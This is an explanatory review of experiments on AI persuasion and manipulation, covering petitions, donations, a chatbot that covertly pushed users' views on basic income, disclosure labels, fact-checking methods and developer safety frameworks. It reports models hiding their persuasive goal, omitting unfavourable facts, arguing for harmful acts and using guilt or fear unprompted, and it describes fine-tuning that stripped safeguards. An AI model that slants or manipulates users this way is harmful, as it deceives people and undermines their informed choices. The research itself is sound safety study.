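*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, a model tried to get people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, voting reform or the treatment of mother pigs. A control group talked to a model about something unrelated, such as recycling. To count as having signed, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

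The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. By contrast, framing had negligible effects on behaviour in Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis.

Part of the increase may have little to do with how the model argued. Every persuasive prompt told the model to get a signature, so people in those conditions spent several minutes on the petition while the control group talked about something else. A control conversation in which the model only described the petition and asked people to sign would show how much the arguing added.

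The second experiment compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the model did | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely among the other seven | +23.7 |
| Planning | Got people to say when, where and how they would act | +21.2 |
| Commitment | Led people from small agreements to a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotion, identity, regret, facts about impact | Four separate strategies | Between +16.2 and +20.6 |
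| Facts about the issue | Gave evidence and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 |

With about 1,000 people per strategy, the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance, but the 7.5-point gap between the top and the bottom probably isn't. Facts about the issue raised signing a great deal, but no more than any other strategy did.

Facts did have an advantage in changing attitudes. In the first experiment, the issue-information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn from a pool of 200 others. The effects on signing were about 12 and 13 points, respectively. The second experiment gave a similar result, with facts among the best strategies for changing attitudes. Across conditions, how much people felt they had learned was closely correlated with attitude change (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second)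 but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

The researchers also found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. The correlation coefficient was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures are weak evidence. With only eight points, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.60 to 0.79, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. The issue-information prompt's poor results are better evidence because they come from comparing large groups of people directly.

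### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the mismatch with a distinction from research on campaigning between persuasion, which changes what someone thinks, and mobilization, which gets someone who already agrees to act. In their experiments, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

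Suppose 50 people support a petition and 50 oppose it. One prompt supplies facts that move every opponent 20 points up a 100-point attitude scale but leave them all mildly opposed. The average attitude rises by 10 points, and nobody new signs. Another prompt gets 15 supporters who had been putting it off to sign. Signing rises by 15 percentage points, and the average attitude doesn't change. An experimenter who measured only attitudes would conclude that the second prompt had failed.

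A supporter already accepts the case, so more evidence for it adds little. In the weighted sum, her attitude is close to +1, but the formula has no term for whether she acts on it. Help with planning could lead her to act.

The split between supporters and others was an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters' attitudes had no room to rise, and concluded that it did not. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and people may need more convincing before they do something demanding or risky.

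### Facts about what a donation achieves

Perhaps facts do motivate action when they are about the action. Hackenburg and colleagues used such facts in their last experiment with expert persuaders, prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations achieve. Claude competed with 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation with Claude or a canvasser, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

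People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

However, every AI conversation used the same strategy, so the experiment can't show that the facts raised the money. An emotional appeal from the same model might have raised as much. The AI had also beaten canvassers from this firm at changing attitudes, so it may simply be better at text conversations. People's ratings of their conversation partners also don't show that facts were the AI's main advantage. Its biggest leads over the canvassers were on helping people plan to give (15.0 points out of 100) and building commitment (12.6). Explaining what a donation achieves came third (10.3), although that was the AI's assignment.

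In the petition experiments, facts about the impact of signing did no worse than facts about the issue, but their advantage was at most 4.4 points and may have been close to zero. The kind of fact could still matter more for donations, where people may want to know what their money buys. A donation experiment could test this by prompting the same model for each kind of fact separately and keeping the number of claims equal.

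### How long the effects last

A signature counts even if the signer loses interest the next day, whereas a changed opinion matters only if it lasts until the person votes or otherwise acts on it.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after the first of their 2025 experiments and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. After five weeks, its effect had fallen from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, leaving 57% of it. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case fell by almost the same amount, from 0.35 to 0.20, which suggests that opinion changes from talking to a chatbot last about as long as those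 from watching a video.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the expert-persuader experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

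If the AI's effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, it would have been about a tenth of a point after five months and practically zero after ten. So the effect may fade more slowly after the first few weeks and leave a small lasting change. However, these experiments used different models and prompts, and the estimate from the last one is imprecise.

The framing effect that Druckman and Nelson found had disappeared after about ten days. This might mean the effects of information last longer than those of emphasis, but their participants read a single article, and a long conversation could leave a stronger impression for other reasons.

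### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In all the experiments so far, researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that could try to persuade users only when an opportunity arose.

The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters, most of them in California. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. This version could bring up the subject only when it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary-version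 group had a single conversation with a model that openly argued against their view, as in a typical persuasion experiment.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for one overt conversation. The covert argument changed support for paying every adult $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the overt conversation changed it by 21 points.

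Overt persuasion moved these people about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, which is close to the AI's effect in the debater experiments, so they were not unusually hard to persuade.

#### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked the subject because it relates to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of the people in that group had still never seen a mention.

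Rarity explains only part of the gap, however. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it influenced people only through those conversations, the effect on the people it reached is 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07. The middle row of this table is hypothetical:

| | Share reached | Effect on those reached | Average effect |
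|---|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation | 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Overt strength with covert reach | 51% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Covert argument | 51% | 0.07 | 0.034 |

Limited reach halves the effect. The weakness of the covert messages then cuts it by a factor of about five, so it matters more than limited reach.

The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per overt conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention can't have the same effect as a long, information-dense conversation. That fits the earlier results, but they counted words, not factual claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shortage of facts explains the difference.

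Getting more of these mentions did not seem to make persuasion more effective. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but the covert instruction had no larger effect on them.

Fading probably contributed too. The researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, but people might have read a covert message weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. They were not a random group, so this is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did, it would have been about 0.14 by then, still four times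 the covert effect at the end of the eight weeks.

#### When people discuss the subject at length

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues used the same platform for a test that bears more directly on framing. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed one version to argue that social media is good for mental health, using real benefits and research. Its prompt included the line "Keep the framing on benefits", along with instructions not to volunteer any harms and to steer web searches towards favourable sources. The other version gave both sides roughly equal weight.

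The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, about five times the later covert effect. This effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine. One of the five questions asked whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. Agreement that they do fell by 0.19 and was still down by about 0.10 eight weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, compared with an overall effect of 0.06 at that point. A false impression of what scientists think may outlast the attitude it supported, although the difference is too small to be sure.

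This test mixed selection with emphasis, as real slanted answers do. It also shows that an assistant people use for everyday tasks can influence them when they talk with it about the subject for a while, though the researchers paid people to do so.

### Telling people about the persuasion

A company that slanted its chatbot would also risk losing users. People given the covert version of the basic-income chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, with each difference a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. But their actual use and trust did not detectably fall.

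Telling people outright has a much bigger effect if they are told the right thing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that used the information prompt. They picked 60 policy issues on which AI had been fairly persuasive before. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent label, based on the EU's design, saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

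| What people saw | Attitude change (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing from the AI label, since 98% to 99% of every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that labeling written messages did not make them less persuasive either. The EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI since August 2026. This evidence suggests that the rule will do little to limit persuasion.

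A general warning can work about as well as specific disclosure. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some people that models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the model would argue made no detectable difference, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

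The chatbot in the disclosure experiment had the same instructions for everyone, but its effect halved when people knew what those instructions were. People evidently consider both the facts and why someone is giving them. Disclosure therefore has an advantage over a truth constraint, because it can make people wary of true but misleading claims as well as false ones.

Warning people about a chatbot's bias can also make them wary of the truth. In an experiment on economic misconceptions, reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful, but telling people that it was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. These people wrote more and argued back more rather than losing interest, so a false or exaggerated accusation of bias could protect a misconception quite well.

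Disclosure also leaves about half the effect in place, and people may start to ignore a notice they see every day. Above all, disclosure depends on the persuader being honest about its instructions, and a persuader in a covert campaign would not be.

### From the laboratory to the public

Chen and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and then accepting it, two steps that experiments usually combine. Laboratory experiments pay people to receive the message and measure only how far they accept it. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that reach usually matters more. Popular content can reach a hundred times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive message is rarely a hundred times as persuasive as an average one. The vaccine stories on Facebook had a large total effect because they reached so many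 people.

Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, to estimate what it would cost a campaign to reach people. They got 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has a 5% chance of lastingly persuading someone, that is about $74 per person persuaded. Paying people to take part lowered this to between $48 and $53. They estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per person persuaded.

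That comparison depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a real YouTube advertisement. The median estimate from 12 experts was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest estimate, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At 14%, video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot. The covert chatbot had about a tenth of the overt conversation's effect.

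Getting people to talk to a chatbot is also hard, even with an offer of money. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

These findings could mean that laboratory experiments greatly overstate the danger. Velez and colleagues take this view, and point out that few people discuss politics with chatbots. They cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. People who do bring up politics tend to be politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

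On the other reading, the field experiment tested a weak form of persuasion. The instruction limited the model to a sentence or two, and nobody had trained the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company willing to slant its answers whenever users raised a subject themselves would not have to wait for a chance to bring it up, and about 5.75% of the Claude conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Campaigns can also contact voters directly, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI to hold text conversations with them.

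The first reading seems right about slipping an opinion into conversations on other subjects. This happened rarely, had a weak effect and slightly put people off, even though the issue was chosen to make it easy. The reading is less convincing for people who ask a chatbot a political question and read the whole answer. They have chosen to see the answer, and the social media test suggests that a one-sided reply could then influence them noticeably, at least for a few weeks.

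## How to test models for manipulation risk

If a chatbot moves people ten points towards supporting a policy, that number doesn't show whether it taught them something, lied to them or left out half the facts. A fact-checker would catch the lies but not the omissions. Testing for manipulation therefore takes several measurements, and developers' published tests leave out some important ones.

### How automated fact-checking works

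Nobody could check 466,769 claims by hand, so Hackenburg and colleagues automated the job in four steps:

1. GPT-4o read each message from the persuading model and listed the fact-checkable claims in it.
2. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked for evidence on each claim.
3. The same version rated the claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, with a short justification and links to its sources.
4. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, worked out the accurate share for each conversation and averaged the shares.

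To validate the AI's claim counts and accuracy ratings, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their averages correlated with the AI's results at 0.87 for the number of claims (interval 0.84 to 0.90) and 0.84 for accuracy (interval 0.79 to 0.88).

These correlations are high, but they probably overstate how well the process works on typical messages. The researchers chose messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, because a random sample would have contained few inaccurate ones. Most real messages are near the top of the scale, and it is harder to tell a 70 from an 85 than a 10 from a 90.

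Constant errors also don't affect a correlation. If the AI rated every message 15 points lower than the fact-checkers did, the two sets of ratings would still correlate perfectly, but many accurate claims would fall below the cut-off. In addition, all 198 messages came from a single model.

The cut-off also affects the error rate. Costello and colleagues used a similar process with a Perplexity model but called a claim false only if it scored below 40, so a claim rated 45 would be inaccurate under the first rule but not false under theirs. They also started with about 35 claims per conversation, then kept about 12 that were concrete, checkable and relevant to the conspiracy theory. Information density can therefore differ about threefold depending on what researchers count as a claim. Neither claim counts nor error rates are comparable across studies with different rules.

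### What a fact-checker misses

The process rates only what the model said, so its biggest gap is that it misses what the model left out. A one-sided selection of true facts scores 100%, as in the earlier rally example.

Taking claims out of a message can also remove their context. "Injuries at rallies doubled last year" would pass a fact-check if they rose from one to two, but someone who doesn't know the numbers will probably imagine more injuries than that.

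Some claims have no settled answer, and economists may disagree, for example, about whether a tax cut will raise growth. A rating of 50 could mean that the claim is half right, that experts are split or that the search found nothing useful, but the cut-off treats all three as inaccurate. Labelling disputed and unverifiable claims separately would avoid this.

The sources used for fact-checking also change over time. The conversations took place between December 2024 and May 2025, but the fact-checking didn't start until April 2025. An unemployment figure that was correct in December could look wrong by April. Repeating such a check requires the date of each claim and saved copies of the pages the checker used.

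Finally, GPT-4o was often checking its own claims. Web search helps, but a model may still accept a mistake that it would make itself. Having models from several developers rate the same claims, and sending disagreements to a person, would catch some of these errors. It wouldn't catch mistakes that all the models share, and they probably share some because they learn from much of the same text.

### Why a general factuality test is not enough

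A general factuality benchmark measures how often a model makes errors on questions with known answers, but a model's accuracy also depends on its instructions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment, the information prompt made all four models less accurate. In their second, it cut GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims from 70% to 56%. The 70% figure comes from GPT-4.5 trying to persuade in other ways, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is when it simply answers questions.

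The information prompt also affected some models much more than others. In the third experiment, it widened the gap between the most and least accurate of the four models from 17 percentage points to 39. A benchmark could rank these models correctly without showing how inaccurate the worst one is when it tries to persuade.

Testers also cannot assume that newer models are safer in this respect. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

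The election and conspiracy experiments showed that the side a model argues for also matters. A useful accuracy test would therefore have the model argue both sides of an issue, with and without a truth constraint, and check the claims it makes.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Persuasion experiments mostly measure capability, or how far a model can move people when it tries. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) in *It's the Thought that Counts* to measure propensity, or how often a model tries to persuade.

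In APE, a model is told to persuade a user of one of 600 statements. Another model plays the user, who starts out rating the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100. They talk for three rounds. An evaluator model decides whether each message tries to persuade, and another model identifies refusals. The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user changes its mind.

The statements range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and endorsements of plainly harmful acts, such as torturing innocent people. All the models argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also argued for 59 of the 100 plainly harmful ones, although it refused every direct request to help with the same acts. Its safeguards against assisting violence evidently did not cover promoting it.

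Some models from the same period, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, refused almost all of the harmful requests. But safeguards can be easy to remove. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates across five kinds of harm fell from 9–39% to 2% or less.

Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the evaluator agreed with their majority view 84% of the time. GPT-4o's rate on the harmful statements ranged from 56% to 74% when tested with other evaluators and another simulated user. A ten-point gap between two models could therefore come from the choice of evaluator. Costello and colleagues, using APE's evaluator, found a gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 that is too large to explain this way.

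APE's scoring is only yes-or-no because the evaluator was bad at judging degrees of persuasion. On a 100-level scale, the evaluator did no better than chance and kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85.

#### Manipulation without instructions

APE measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. It doesn't show whether the model would manipulate people unprompted.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing that by giving Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation. An AI judge looked for eight tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's replies about public policy and 8.8% of the second's. So the model sometimes used these tactics without being told to, though it still had a goal.

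The model used the tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, which is a reason for caution about any test that uses only AI, including APE. But researchers can't ethically let a chatbot try to talk real people into torture, so AI-only tests may be the best option for the most dangerous subjects.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model's ranking on one manipulation task did not carry over to others, so a single overall ranking would be misleading. It also found that the most extreme rates of manipulation occurred only when prompts explicitly permitted it.

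### Separating facts from framing

An experiment with four versions of the same case could show whether people responded to the facts or to the emphasis, which none of these tests shows.

Suppose everyone reads about whether to allow the rally. Half of the participants get six true facts, three on each side. The other half get the same six plus four more true facts in favour. Within each half, some people read a neutral version that gives both sides equal prominence, and others read a slanted version with a headline about free speech and the favourable facts first. These are invented average attitudes afterwards, on a 0–100 scale:

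| | Neutral emphasis | Slanted emphasis | Effect of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six facts | 52 | 56 | +4 |
| Ten facts | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Effect of the added facts | +8 | +14 | |

A main effect is the average effect of changing one thing across both versions of the other. The interaction is how much the effect of one depends on the other:

main effect of added facts = (8 + 14) ÷ 2 = 11

main effect of slanted emphasis = (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7

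interaction = 14 − 8 = 6

In this example, facts matter more than emphasis, but adding facts has a much larger effect when the emphasis supports them. A tester who used only slanted versions would credit the facts with 14 points, 6 of which depend on the slant.

The interaction could also be negative. In the earlier council example, it was 0.64 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.16, because the free-speech frame made the fact about safety count for less. An experiment should therefore include both facts that are relevant to the consideration the frame emphasizes and facts that aren't.

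The four extra facts also change the balance of the evidence from three against three to seven against three. Another version with two extra facts on each side would show how much of the effect comes from the amount of information and how much from its one-sidedness. The researchers could keep the length equal by adding explanation, but no new claims, to the six-fact versions.

Measuring interactions takes a lot of people. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 16 points after adjusting for people's initial attitudes, 500 people per version gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for each main effect and 1.4 for the interaction. Such an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 2 points or an interaction of about 4 points. Detecting a 2-point interaction with the same reliability would take four times as many people.

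A live chatbot makes testing harder because it may not stick to its list of facts. Excluding conversations in which it strayed would undo the random assignment, since curious participants probably draw out more extra facts than others. It would be better to analyze everyone in their assigned group and report how often the chatbot strayed.

### Measuring false impressions

Researchers can test whether a conversation made people's beliefs more accurate by asking factual questions before and after it, since attitude scales don't measure accuracy. The questions can include some about facts that would weaken the model's case, which it may have left out.

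Suppose that 5 of the last 100 rallies had injuries and 30 caused property damage. (These numbers and the guesses below are invented.) The chatbot mentions only the injuries:

| | True number | Average guess before | Average guess after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rallies with injuries | 5 | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Rallies with property damage | 30 | 25 | 10 | +15 |

All the chatbot's claims were true, and people now know the right number of injuries. But they have wrongly concluded that property damage is rare too. Evaluators who asked only about injuries would count the conversation as a success.

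Most conspiracy theories are either true or false, so Costello and colleagues could directly measure the accuracy of people's beliefs. Policy tests need separate factual questions to measure accuracy, because no level of support for a policy is factually correct or incorrect.

#### Counting what the model left out

A tester could also measure omission directly. Before the test, supporters and opponents of a policy would each list the five true facts they consider most important. Then:

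omission gap = share of favourable facts mentioned − share of unfavourable facts mentioned

A model that mentions all five favourable facts and one of the five unfavourable ones has a gap between the two shares of 100% − 20%, or 80 percentage points. A model that mentions no facts has a gap of zero, so the tester should report both shares as well as the gap.

If each side writes its own list, nobody has to agree on which facts matter most. But the measure makes sense only when both sides have a serious case. A model that explains why the Earth is round shouldn't lose marks for leaving out flat-earth arguments.

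Researchers could test whether the omissions mattered by comparing people who heard the model's version with people who got all ten facts from the start. If the first group averages 62 and the second 54, the model's version left people 8 points more favourable than the full set of facts would have. Gehlbach and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their school experiment. This comparison gives a rough answer to Druckman's question about what people would prefer if they had the best available information, although someone still has to choose the facts.

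#### Actions, follow-up and susceptible people

A good test would also measure what people do and check their attitudes again later, because attitudes are a poor guide to actions and tend to fade.

What people say in public can also differ from what they believe. In their last study, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for it, both raised belief by more than 20 points, but they raised the share willing to post in its favour by only 8.8 and 8.5 percentage points respectively, and neither of those increases was quite statistically significant.

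People may be more careful about what they share than about what they come to believe. If so, a test that measures only belief would overstate how far people spread a false theory after hearing it. But nobody published these posts, and people might behave differently on a real account.

A modest average effect can also hide a large effect on people who are especially easy to persuade. Across the four studies, the difference between hearing a case for a theory and a case against it was an estimated 17.5 points in the least susceptible quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most susceptible quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction.

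### Counting tactics or measuring effects

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that tests should pay more attention to how a model persuades, relative to what happens to the people it persuades. Outcomes depend heavily on the person, so persuading someone to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. People agree much more widely that it is wrong to gaslight someone, or make them doubt their own sense of reality, than they do about which outcomes are harmful. Developers can also look for such tactics before release. Tactics that impair a person's reasoning also make a bad decision more likely.

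Akbulut and colleagues found no simple relationship between the amount of manipulation and harmful outcomes, contrary to what that last argument implies. The model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but often changed no more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacks on outsiders were associated with more.

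These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A model might resort to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Still, the results are a good reason not to measure a model's influence by counting its tactics.

A more basic problem is that the later test's eight tactics leave out cherry-picking facts and framing outcomes as gains or losses, both of which El-Sayed and colleagues included in their 2024 map of persuasive mechanisms. A model could mislead people with selected true facts, or calmly invent statistics, and the test might record no manipulation.

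Measuring outcomes would detect both, along with any method nobody had thought to list. It would also distinguish a model whose guilt trips fail from a polite one that changes thousands of minds. But a model that corrects a widespread myth would score as high as one that spreads it, unless the test also measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

Outcome results also vary with the setting, so passing a test in one country or on one subject is weak evidence of how a model will do elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. In health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than one-sided information cards to strengthen people's existing views. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually persuasive. Results from India differed significantly from those from the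 UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Outcomes are the better guide to how much influence a model has, but whether that influence is manipulative depends on how the model persuades people. Testers should check for false claims and omissions before checking for guilt trips, because these models persuade mostly with factual claims.

### What developers and regulators require

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a formal threshold for manipulation in September of that year. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The April version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory.

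The threshold depends on outcomes, so a model could reach it using only true claims, while one that lied constantly but persuaded nobody would not. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a comparison without AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. The model did not reach the company's alert level, which is meant to warn before a model reaches the threshold.

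OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original 2023 version had tracked it as one of four main risks. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Kowal and colleagues describe some of OpenAI's persuasion tests, including one in which a model tries to get another to donate money and one in which it tries to get the other to say a keyword. These tests reward success, whether or not the model tells the truth.

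Anthropic published a study in 2024 in which people read short arguments written by its models. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but set no threshold for persuasion, because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI signed the code, so it committed to assessing manipulation even though it left persuasion out of its own framework.

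The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulation. The ban tests both process and outcome, though Akbulut and colleagues describe it as mainly about harmful outcomes. It applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that shifts views on tuition fees by ten points would probably fall outside the ban, even if it lied.

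| Standard | What it looks at | Persuasion or accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Changes in belief and behaviour that could cause severe harm | Persuasion |
| Google DeepMind's published experiments | Belief, behaviour and eight manipulative tactics | Persuasion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Other risks | Neither |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | Other risks | Neither |
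| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale persuasion, deception and personal targeting | Persuasion, with accuracy only as part of deception |
| AI Act ban | Manipulative or deceptive techniques and significant harm | Both in part, but with no test of claim accuracy |

The timing of tests matters as well as their content. Under its framework, Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, which it judges partly from general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its risk tests, but the framework doesn't require them.

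A rule like this could have missed OpenAI's update to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, which made the model more persuasive and less accurate with no known change in size. A general benchmark might not detect either change, but a short persuasion test with fact-checking after each update could.
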